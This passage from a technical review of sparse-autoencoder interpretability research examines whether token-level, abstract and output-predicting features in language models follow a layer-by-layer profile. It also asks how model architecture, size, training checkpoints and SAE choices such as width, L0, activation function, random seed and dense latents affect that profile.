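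This doesn't explain why early and late layers resemble each other, though. Multiplying all of a layer's vectors by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, as Usama and Jung note, so growth in length alone can't make two layers more or less similar. And if the late layers barely changed their input, their vectors should resemble those of the middle layers just before them. The vectors can only become more like those of the early layers again if some late layers change them substantially.

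Steady growth of the residual stream doesn't explain the profile of Llama 3.1 70B either. If every layer wrote a vector of the same size, each layer's contribution relative to the stream would decline smoothly. Csordás and colleagues instead found a plateau, a drop and a final rise, so training must have contributed to that shape.

Models also seem to partly offset the growth. After normalizing a vector, each block multiplies it by learned weights, $\gamma$. Srivastava and Kanan (*LayerRoPE*, 2026) found that these weights grow and change direction with depth in 16 models from nine families. They interpret this as a code for each layer's position. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests a simpler possibility, that larger weights help later blocks write the larger vectors they need. But some of the 16 models use Post-Norm designs, so the growth of a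 Pre-LN stream can't fully explain the pattern.

In controlled runs with models of different depths, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that the variance of the residual stream grew substantially, while the variance of the blocks' outputs grew only moderately. This fits the view that much of the growth comes from block outputs adding up.

Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized vector at layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, to make deep layers more useful. It lowered training loss in their experiments. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the scaling moved computation to earlier layers and made final predictions readable at shallower layers. So changing the normalization can move the part of the network that predicts the output,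 even if it doesn't remove it.

These experiments all measure how much layers change the stream or how much the model depends on them, not which features they hold. The order of feature types may be less sensitive to normalization. Yun and colleagues found that dictionary units in BERT, which uses Post-LN, still ran from low-level to high-level with depth. But BERT also differs from current language models in its training task, so this isn't a clean test. A better test would train SAEs the same way on every layer of Sun and colleagues' two small models and compare the feature types. For now, the evidence suggests that architecture affects where the changes happen and how large they are, but not that it creates the order by itself.

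### Model size

Sawmya and colleagues applied one SAE, trained on Pythia-12B, to ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The smaller models have shorter vectors, so the researchers first rotated each model's vectors into the 12B model's space. They then counted how many of the SAE's labeled concepts became active:

- Below 200 million parameters, fewer than 5% were active.
- At 410 million, about 95% were.
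- Above 1 billion, the share stayed above 98%.

The rotation may explain some of the apparent sudden arrival of abstract features between 160 and 410 million parameters. The researchers checked how well each rotated model preserved the 12B model's similarities between pairs of questions. The correlation was only 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply from 410 million parameters onwards. A small model could represent a concept but be counted as missing it because the rotation doesn't line up its representation with the 12B model's latent.

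The labels are also rough. The researchers included a latent only if its label had at most one error on ten test examples, and one label that passed was "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis". Most importantly, they ran their layer-by-layer analysis only on the 12B model. Their size results concern which concepts are present, so they don't show whether small models have the same early, middle and late division.

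### Do abstract features appear later in training?

Studies of training checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) suggest that the features at a given layer change noticeably during training. This would mean that the division doesn't depend only on the architecture.

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied six checkpoints of llm-jp-3-1.8B, a Japanese and English model with 24 layers. They trained a separate SAE on layer 12 of each checkpoint, with 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time, and labeled 100 latents per checkpoint by hand. Early in training, most latents fired on seemingly random fragments. Token-level latents became more common up to the middle of training, and concept-level ones increased after that. One latent at step 10,000 fired on "known", while one at the final step, 988,240, fired where a Japanese or English text defined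 a term.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, followed features more continuously. They started each checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous one, so that a latent could keep its identity as the model changed. They tested three sizes of Pythia and two of GPT-2. For each feature, they took the 25 examples that activated it most at the end of training and compared their vectors at every earlier step $t$:

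$$M(t) = \overline{\text{Sim}}_{\text{feature}}(t) - \overline{\text{Sim}}_{\text{random}}(t)$$

The score compares the average similarity among a feature's examples with the average among random ones. Token-level features scored high from the start, while concept-level features started lower and rose, mostly smoothly. Running the series backwards from the final checkpoint gave similar curves, so the result doesn't depend on which end the SAEs started from.

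The two studies' results differ at the start of training. Xu and colleagues found token-level features before any training, whereas Inaba and colleagues found mostly uninterpretable latents at their first checkpoints. Xu and colleagues mainly used layer 4 of 24 in Pythia-410M, while Inaba and colleagues used layer 12 of 24 in a different model, and a token's identity may be easier to recover nearer the input. The early token-level score is also not very surprising, because examples that share a token start from the same embedding and their vectors can be similar before the model has learned anything.

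Both studies still find that concept-level features develop during training, while the architecture stays the same. This is good evidence that the abstract part of the division is learned, but weaker evidence that features divide by depth. Inaba and colleagues studied one layer. Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis at layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 of Pythia-410M, but they compared how features develop, not how common each type is at each layer. Token-level features could develop before concept-level ones at every layer without any division between layers.

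Sawmya and colleagues report more abrupt changes during Pythia-12B's training. They applied the SAE from the end of training to 25 checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps, and ended above 99%. Xu and colleagues found that the directions of features kept drifting even after their meanings had settled. A fixed SAE could miss a concept that the model already had in a slightly different direction, so some of these jumps may come from feature directions moving toward their final positions.

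### Mixture-of-experts and looped models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of the many alternative MLPs in a layer. Some of Srivastava and Kanan's 16 models are of this type, and the normalization weights in these models showed the same trend with depth, but that trend doesn't show what types of feature the models hold.

*Qwen-Scope* allows a fairly direct comparison between an ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both have vectors 2,048 numbers long, and Qwen-Scope includes SAEs for every layer of both, each with about 32,000 latents and an L0 of 50. Because the models have 28 and 48 layers respectively, comparing their profiles would also test whether feature types follow layer number or relative depth. However, any difference could come from the models' sizes as well as the experts.

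Looped models run the same layers several times, so a layer's position in the stack differs from the number of steps since the input. A model that runs 12 layers four times reaches layer 1 at steps 1, 13, 25 and 37. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the stages repeated within each loop rather than spreading over the whole computation. In Llama models converted into looped ones, the layers before and after the loop kept the initial and final stages, and the loop repeated the middle ones. The Parcae models resembled a control with the same number of parameters trained with a single pass.

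These results suggest that the stages depend on particular layers' weights rather than on the total number of steps. But these stages describe how attention mixes information between tokens, so testing whether the feature types also repeat would still require SAEs.

### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Most base models are trained further before release, to follow instructions or to reason at length, but there is little evidence on whether this changes the division. Csordás and colleagues tested how far into the network a model still used each token of a math problem. Small models trained from scratch on math used more layers for later steps of a calculation. A Llama model they fine-tuned on math mostly didn't, which suggests that fine-tuning may leave the existing use of depth largely in place. But they looked at only a few examples and didn't measure feature types.

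The available Qwen dictionaries don't quite allow a matched test of instruction tuning or model size. Qwen-Scope covers the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and 8B, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* covers the instruction-tuned versions. But Qwen-Scope's SAEs were trained on Qwen's own pretraining data, and the other set was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public set of educational web pages. If the instruction-tuned model seemed to have more abstract features, the difference could come from the SAEs' training data instead of the tuning. Comparing sizes within Qwen-Scope has a similar problem, because its largest ordinary model, the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, is also the only instruction-tuned one.

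No one appears to have published depth profiles of feature types that use the same SAE recipe across several model families, or that compare ordinary with mixture-of-experts models. The SAE profiles so far come mostly from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the main evidence from a 70-billion-parameter model uses no SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 should make it practical to compare sizes within one family. There also appear to be no matched profiles of a base model and its versions after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning for reasoning, and distillation from another model.

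## Can the way a sparse autoencoder is trained create or move the pattern?

A training choice that varies from layer to layer, such as the number of latents in *GPT and Prejudice*, can make the features found in two layers differ even when the layers represent the same kinds of thing. Using the same setting at every layer can also distort the pattern, because it may suit some layers better than others. Most studies of these choices cover only a few layers and don't count feature types, so much of the evidence is indirect.

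### Dictionary width

A larger SAE can divide a broad feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a small SAE might have one latent for place names where a larger one has separate latents for rivers, countries and single cities. Widening an SAE can therefore make a layer look more token-like. In GPT-2 Small, Cho and colleagues increased the width from 4 to 32 times the number of dimensions in the model's vectors, and the prevalence of single-token latents rose from 0.8% to 1.48%, roughly in proportion to the width to the power 0.3.

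If the same relation held in *GPT and Prejudice*, the extra width of the deepest SAEs (two thirds more latents) would make single-token latents about 17% more common. The extra width would hide part of a decline with depth rather than create one.

Absorption also changes what latents respond to. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from earlier work, in which an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". Both should fire on "lion". But the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the starts-with-L direction to the "lion" latent, so that the general latent doesn't fire on that word. Because absorption leaves such gaps in general latents, a layer with many nested concepts could look more token-like than it is. None of the studies discussed here measured absorption layer by layer.

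Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that SAE latents are not "canonical units", because the set an SAE finds changes with its width. If they are right, no single width gives the correct share of abstract features at a layer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their work and reaches a partly similar view.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found more stability across SAE sizes. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE. They also tracked broad and narrow features in three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species). Some broad features disappeared as the SAEs grew and then returned at the largest sizes, so widening an SAE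 doesn't always make its latents narrower. But because these results come from one vector per text, they don't show how width affects different layers of a language model.

### An L0 that suits some layers and not others

L0 affects what latents mean as well as how many fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove this for a case with two features. Suppose a layer represents the word "patient" and medical context as two perpendicular directions of equal strength, and the SAE may use only one latent per token. The word appears outside medical text on a share $P_1$ of tokens and inside it on a share $P_{12}$. One latent stands for medical context. The other points a fraction $\alpha$ towards the word and $1-\alpha$ towards medical context, and the average error is

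$$E(\alpha) = \frac{P_1(1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12}(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

If both shares are 1%, a pure word latent ($\alpha = 1$) gives an error of 0.01, because the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present. An even mixture ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives an error of 0.005. Training therefore turns a latent for "patient" into one for "patient" in medical text, although nothing in the language model has changed. Some mixing reduces the error if the two features ever occur together.

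Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same thing in a larger artificial dataset with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and with an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a lower reconstruction error than the correct one (2.73 versus 4.88), so good reconstruction didn't show that the latents were right.

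This would change the shape of a depth profile if the number of active features changes with depth. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) found signs of such a change in four small BERT models. They broke each layer's vectors into sparse combinations of directions and estimated how many directions it took to represent a typical vector. The number was lowest at the embedding layer, rose with depth, and fell again in the last layers.

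If current language models behave the same way, an L0 that suits the first layer is too low for the middle layers. Word latents would then turn into word-in-context latents in the middle and back into word latents near the output. A change in the number of features could therefore produce a three-part profile even if their types stayed the same.

But this is only a possibility. BERT fills in missing words rather than predicting the next one, so its last layers may differ from those of current models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments also show no clear change with depth. They used SAEs to detect known concepts at layers 5 and 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, and performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 at all three. But they thought testing every layer would take too much compute, and none of these three is near the input or output, where Deng and colleagues found the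 fewest active features. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may mix features at most depths.

The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso halved the dictionary to 25 latents on the artificial dataset, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6. *GPT and Prejudice* kept L0 at 50 active latents while using wider SAEs for deeper layers, so the deepest SAEs would have been the most likely to have too low an L0.

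### Activation functions

The activation function determines how an SAE keeps its L0 low. With ReLU, a training penalty has to keep most latents at zero. BatchTopK loosens TopK by fixing the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, sets a latent to zero when it falls below a learned threshold.

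TopK makes L0 the same at every layer, even if some layers have more active features than others. JumpReLU lets L0 vary between layers, as it does in the first layers of the standard Gemma Scope set. This variation can make layers hard to compare, but it isn't always a flaw. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths. Choosing SAEs with similar L0 improved Balagansky and colleagues' matching between layers. This choice might make the comparison fairer, but it might also make the SAEs at some layers worse.

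### Random seeds

In 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported, based on two seeds, that training was robust to the random seed at layers 2, 6 and 10. Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement between seeds in 2025. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one and called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

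Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on the same MLP in Pythia-160M from different random seeds, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds for the Pythia MLP, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Some of these latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Overlap was lower for wider SAEs and higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, which may explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs found more agreement.

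Overlap was also lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle layers, where it was fairly constant. Individual latents are therefore least reproducible near the two ends of the model, where the three-part division places token-like and output-predicting features. But a depth profile only shows the share of each type of latent at each layer. If one run learns a latent for words that start with "Tor" and another instead learns one for words that start with "Div", the share of token-level latents stays the same.

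Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, to see which latents change between runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Automatic explanations of unstable latents contained the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. They contained "phrase" 4.1% of the time, compared with 32.0% for stable ones. At this layer, then, latents for the form of words depend most on the seed.

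The share of unstable latents varied widely with the activation function. At an L0 of about 60, it was 0.3% with ReLU, 3.4% with JumpReLU and nearly 10% with TopK or BatchTopK. The ReLU SAE also explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for TopK). Longer training reduced the unstable share in the TopK SAEs, but it leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Together, though, the unstable latents covered nearly the same subspace in every run, so they aren't just noise. The SAEs seem to have divided one region of the model's space in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Removing unstable latents from the GPT-2 SAEs harmed predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable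 ones. A model may still have a real region for the form of words, while the number of latents an SAE assigns to it depends on how the SAE is trained.

Gerasimov and colleagues also measured the unstable share at several depths and widths. The table gives their results for the narrowest and widest SAEs, at layers 4, 7 and 10 of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M and layers 7, 12 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Model | Latents per SAE | Shallowest layer | Middle layer | Deepest layer |
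|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 21.9% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 65,536 | 8.8% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 16,384 | 13.6% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 65,536 | 4.9% | 46.8% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% |

With narrow SAEs, instability is highest at the shallowest layer of all three models. With wide SAEs, the decline is much smaller in GPT-2, absent in Gemma, and replaced by a peak in Pythia. That peak, 46.8%, is so far from the other values that it may reflect a training problem. Even without Pythia, the table shows that changing only the SAE width can change how instability varies with depth. It doesn't show whether width has a similar effect on feature types, which Gerasimov and colleagues examined only at layer 7.

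Seeds also affect the studies that match latents across layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they think Balagansky and colleagues probably depended on this to match latents successfully. Shared starting weights could make the dictionaries of neighboring layers look more alike than independent starting weights would, which could hide a boundary. Shared weights might also help explain why Cho and colleagues found matches for more of the latents in Gemma's later layers than in GPT-2's.

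### Training data and oversized vectors

An SAE reduces its error fastest by learning features for whatever is common in its training text. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five datasets and found that pairs of them shared 26% to 59% of their features. SAEs can perform well and still differ in this way. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

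Training the SAEs on the same text at every layer avoids the most obvious bias, but a few tokens can still affect some layers more than others. For example, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's vector is enormous in the middle layers. Because SAEs minimize squared error, a vector 100 times longer than the rest can contribute 10,000 times as much to the loss. An SAE trained where this vector is large might use latents for it that SAEs at other layers use for ordinary text, which could create a step in the profile at the layer where the vector grows. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such activations as a general problem for SAEs but doesn't test this effect on feature types.

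### Single-token latents in different SAE families

Cho and colleagues compare SAE families most directly. They studied 3.9 million latents from GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They grouped the SAEs into three families. The first combines Gemma Scope with GPT-2's RES-JB, the second is Llama Scope, and the third consists of BatchTopK SAEs from independent developers.

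They detected single-token latents in two ways. One used the strict rules about a latent's 20 strongest activations. The other used no text. It compared each decoder vector with the embedding of every token and selected a latent if it met two conditions:

- Its cosine similarity with the closest token is above 0.2.
- The relative gap between its closest and second-closest tokens is among the largest 1% in that layer.

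By the activation rules, single-token latents were 46 times as prevalent in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B, but the comparison is weak. Cho and colleagues define prevalence as the count over all layers divided by the width of one layer. If they applied that definition here, Gemma's 0.14% is about 23 latents and Llama's figure is one. The two models also have different tokenizers, and their SAEs differ in width, training data and activation function. Llama Scope's developers converted the Llama SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU after training, which Cho and colleagues say is why the activation rules find almost nothing in them.

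The decoder method gives a much smaller gap. It selects 3,759 of 688,128 latents in Gemma-2-9B (0.55%) and 2,872 of 1,048,576 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.27%), a twofold difference.

Cho and colleagues also applied the decoder method to eight SAEs of different designs, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents. In six of them, the method selected 0.92–0.99% of the latents. This is close to the maximum of about 1% for any layer, because a latent must be in the top 1% by gap to be selected. Cho and colleagues take the similar percentages as a sign that the activation function hardly matters at middle layers, but SAEs this close to the maximum could still differ a lot in how token-like they are. The method selected only 0.38% and 0.42% in the other two, Gated and P-Anneal, so the design does matter in some cases.

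The ceiling also limits what the method can show about depth, because the measured share can't exceed 1% even in an early layer full of single-token latents. Cho and colleagues found 91% of GPT-2's single-token latents at layer 0, but no more than 6% of Gemma-2-2B's at any one layer. They used the activation rules for GPT-2 and the decoder method for Gemma, so the difference could come from the method as well as the models.

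Their counts still allow a useful comparison within one model. The table shows the share of latents at each layer that the decoder method selects, with two SAE families per model:

| Model and SAE family | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 0.50% | 0.95% | 0.82% | 0.79% | 0.37% | 0.47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.79% | 0.20% | 0.91% | 0.69% | 0.25% | 0.51% |
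| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 0.54% | 0.36% | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.78% | 0.82% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 0.72% | 0.27% | 0.08% | 0.18% | 0.45% | 0.49% |

At layer 5 of Gemma-3-1B, single-token latents are common in the Gemma Scope SAEs and almost absent in the BatchTopK SAEs. In Gemma-2-2B, layer 1 has the highest share of single-token latents in one SAE family and the lowest in the other. Each comparison uses the same model and detection method, so the difference must come from the SAEs. But the BatchTopK SAEs are twice as wide and their training differed in several other ways, so the table doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

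The later values are also ambiguous because Gemma ties its input and output embeddings. A decoder vector close to a token's embedding could represent that token in the input or promote it as the next token. A late rise might therefore come from latents that predict the output rather than from a return of token-level latents.

### The effects of removing single-token latents

Cho and colleagues set latent $i$ to zero by replacing the vector $x$ with $x - f_i d_i$ wherever the latent was active. They measured how much this changed the score of the latent's token, and used the logit lens to see how much it disrupted later layers.

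In Gemma-2-2B, late latents had a much larger direct effect on the token's score than early ones. With Gemma Scope, the effect averaged −0.262 in the last quarter of the layers and −0.020 in the first quarter. With BatchTopK, the averages were −0.182 and −0.006. Disruption to later layers was 7 to 16 times larger for early latents than for late ones.

Part of that disruption may simply reflect how many layers come later. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, while one in the last quarter has about three. If the measure adds up the effects on all later layers, equal disruption at each would make the total for the early layer about seven times the total for the late one.

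The direct effect doesn't increase with depth in every model either. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was largest at layer 1 (−1.83) and shrank to −0.28 by layer 29. Cho and colleagues tested this model only with Llama Scope SAEs, so the difference could come from the model or the SAEs.

The families also differed in how replaceable their latents seemed. For Gemma Scope and BatchTopK, removing latents from 92–100% of the starting layers significantly disrupted at least one later layer, compared with 31–34% for Llama Scope. For 96–98% of Llama Scope latents, the latent's token stayed within twice its original rank after the latent was removed, which suggests that other latents carried the same information. The figure was 62–71% for most of the other SAEs but 91% for Gemma Scope on Gemma-3-1B, so this measure doesn't completely separate the families.

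The activation function alone doesn't seem to explain these differences. Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of latents for the same token in the same model, and the BatchTopK latents caused nearly twice as much disruption as Gemma Scope's, which use JumpReLU. But when they compared 142 pairs from TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of equal width at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the JumpReLU latents had the larger effect. Removing one lowered its token by 311 ranks on average, compared with 200 for TopK.

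This reversal is weak evidence because it comes from one layer and has a p-value of 0.036. In the same set of SAEs, the average change in the token's score was larger for TopK at three of its four L0 settings. A comparison of two JumpReLU SAEs at that layer is more convincing. Median damage, on a logarithmic scale, was 2.06 for an independent developer's SAE and 0.51 for Gemma Scope's, so something other than the activation function has a large effect.

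The choice of SAE family mattered more for function words than for code and math tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope and BatchTopK gave similar counts of the later layers a latent disrupts for 93% of pairs on code and math tokens, but for only 29% of pairs on function words. A profile measured on code could therefore depend less on the SAE than one measured on ordinary prose.

### Which parts of a profile depend on training

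The *level* of a profile clearly depends on the SAE. The prevalence of single-token latents in GPT-2 nearly doubled in wider SAEs, and Dooms and Wilhelm's lookup table removed most of the token-level latents from their SAEs. A figure such as "20% of the latents at this layer are abstract" therefore describes the particular SAE as much as the model.

The evidence about boundaries is less direct. Uneven L0 seems to explain part of the early boundary in Gemma Scope, and Cho and colleagues' counts show peaks and dips that appear in one SAE family but not in another. A boundary found with only one family could therefore easily be an artifact.

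The broad order has held up better. No training recipe in these studies reversed the rise in token entropy or nonlocality from the early to the middle layers. The order of single-token counts changes with the family, but these counts cover at most 1% of the latents in each layer and leave out most token-level ones.

None of these studies trained SAEs on every layer of one model with a baseline recipe and then changed one choice at a time, which would separate the model's contribution from the recipe's. For a 26-layer model, researchers might compare the baseline with one other width, two other L0 settings, two other activation functions and one other dataset. With three seeds for each of these seven recipes, they would need 546 SAEs. They should choose one of the L0 settings separately for each layer, perhaps with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method, which looks for the L0 where decoder vectors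 overlap least.

The researchers would then classify the latents by what activates them and by what they write to the output. If a boundary moved when only L0 changed, it would probably be an artifact. If the same order appeared with every recipe, SAE training would be unlikely to explain it. Gerasimov and colleagues have already trained 21 SAEs for each of GPT-2's 12 layers with a single recipe, so classifying those latents would show how much a profile varies with the seed alone.

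## Are densely firing latents signal or noise, and do they shape the pattern?

Many SAEs contain dense latents, which researchers usually define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. These latents are hard to explain from the text that activates them, so researchers suspected they were artifacts of training. Dense latents could also distort a depth profile, because a few of them can account for much of an SAE's activity.

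The usual sparsity penalty does little to prevent them, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), a set of research notes from Google DeepMind. An L0 penalty depends only on the sum of the latents' firing frequencies $p_i$:

$$\text{L0} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

One latent that fires on 30% of tokens therefore adds as much to the sparsity penalty as 300 latents that each fire on 0.1%. If the frequent latent reduces the reconstruction error more, training tends to keep it. TopK limits only the total number of active latents, so it has the same weakness.

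### Counting latents or counting activity

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 70, and 100 of the latents each fire on 30% of tokens. An average token then activates 30 of these dense latents, so 0.6% of the dictionary produces 43% of all activations. The other 16,284 latents account for the remaining 40 activations per token, so they each fire on about 0.25% of tokens on average.

Now suppose that all the dense latents and 10% of the others predict the output. Output-predicting latents then make up 10.5% of the dictionary by count, but 49% when latents are weighted by how often they fire. Both figures describe the same layer correctly, but the output-predicting group would look small in a profile based on counts and dominant in one weighted by firing frequency.

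Dense latents could also affect the rest of the dictionary. A TopK SAE with 70 places per token would have only 40 left for sparse latents at this layer, but all 70 at a layer without dense latents. Two layers with the same L0 may therefore have different numbers of places for sparse latents, which could matter because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents mix features when L0 is too low.

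### Removing the dense directions

Some dense latents looked like real signals even in early research. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* examined the densest latents in several SAEs trained in different ways on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found that the top two were always the same. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more strongly later in the text, and the other was active on about 35% and fired more strongly earlier. But the ten densest latents often included pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors, and the less dense latent in each pair seemed uninterpretable. The researchers guessed that these pairs were signs of failed optimization.

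In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the model's activations or from SAE training. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed the part of every activation vector that lay in that subspace and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training tended to produce dense latents whatever the data, the new SAE should have learned new ones.

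An SAE trained on vectors with the dense latents' subspace removed learned almost no dense latents. When the researchers instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, the SAE still learned many dense latents. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents stabilized within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training didn't remove them.

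This is good evidence that something in the activations causes dense latents, but weaker evidence that each one is a feature. The comparison matched the number of latents removed, but dense latents probably account for much more of the variation in the vectors. An SAE might use frequent latents for any high-variation directions, whether or not the model uses those directions. A stricter comparison would remove a non-dense subspace with the same amount of variation. Layer 25 is also the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, where dense latents are unusually common.

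The individual latents are less stable than the subspace. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, found that SAEs with different random seeds learned the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar for unstable latents in GPT-2. The position of the subspace is therefore better evidence about the model than the number of latents an SAE uses to cover it.

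### Why dense latents form opposite pairs

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also measured how often dense latents come in opposite pairs. For each latent $i$, they compared its encoder and decoder vectors with those of every other latent and took the highest product of the two cosine similarities:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left[ \cos\!\left(e_i, e_j\right) \cdot \cos\!\left(d_i, d_j\right) \right]$$

Here $e$ is a latent's encoder vector and $d$ is its decoder vector. If both similarities are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers checked for such pairs and found none. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and Gemma, and in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

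An SAE needs two latents for one direction because its activations can't be negative. If the model stores a quantity that can be high or low, such as position in the text, one latent can represent the high values and another the low ones. Dorrell (2026) proved in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that this is the best solution for a single quantity under an L1 penalty. If the SAE reconstructs the data almost perfectly, its bias is at the median, and the L1 penalty depends on each value's distance from the median.

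For example, suppose the quantity takes the values 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 equally often. With the bias at the median, 4, one latent covers 7 and 9, another covers 1 and 2, and the total distance is 3 + 2 + 0 + 3 + 5 = 13. A single latent would need the bias at the lowest value, 1, for a total of 0 + 1 + 3 + 6 + 8 = 18. But if the values were 0, 0, 0, 5 and 9, the median would be the lowest value, and one latent would be enough. In general, a quantity that is above its minimum more than half the time gets two latents, and neither fires on more than half the tokens.

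This contradicts the idea that the pairs are failures of optimization, at least in Dorrell's simple case, which does not cover TopK or JumpReLU. It also means the SAE produces the pairs even when the model itself represents the quantity. *AbsTopK* introduces an SAE whose activations can be negative, so one latent can represent both ends of a scale such as male and female. According to Dorrell, the opposite pairs disappear with this kind of SAE. An ordinary count of dense latents could therefore be nearly double the number of dense directions.

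### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma-2-2B into six classes, using the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents at each layer. They chose a rough cutoff for each class:

| Class | Test | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with distance from the last period, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position mostly before layer 10; position in the whole text at all depths |
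| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts when the latent fires (AUC above 0.75) | Early layers |
| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the expected direction | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in the ten directions that the output matrix almost ignores | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Dense only in the final layer |
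| PCA | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variation | No clear range reported |

AUC measures how well one variable predicts another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The early classes are the easiest to understand. Predicting a period requires information about how far into the sentence the model is, so it makes sense to keep that information in every vector. But position latents fire on many different tokens, so they aren't token-level. This part of the taxonomy fits a broader idea of early "structural" features better than the usual claim that early features are token-like.

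Context-binding latents seem to have no fixed meaning. A pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether these latents affect the model, the researchers pushed the model's vectors towards one member of a pair. They then asked another language model whether the resulting text was more like the passages that activated that member or those that activated its partner.

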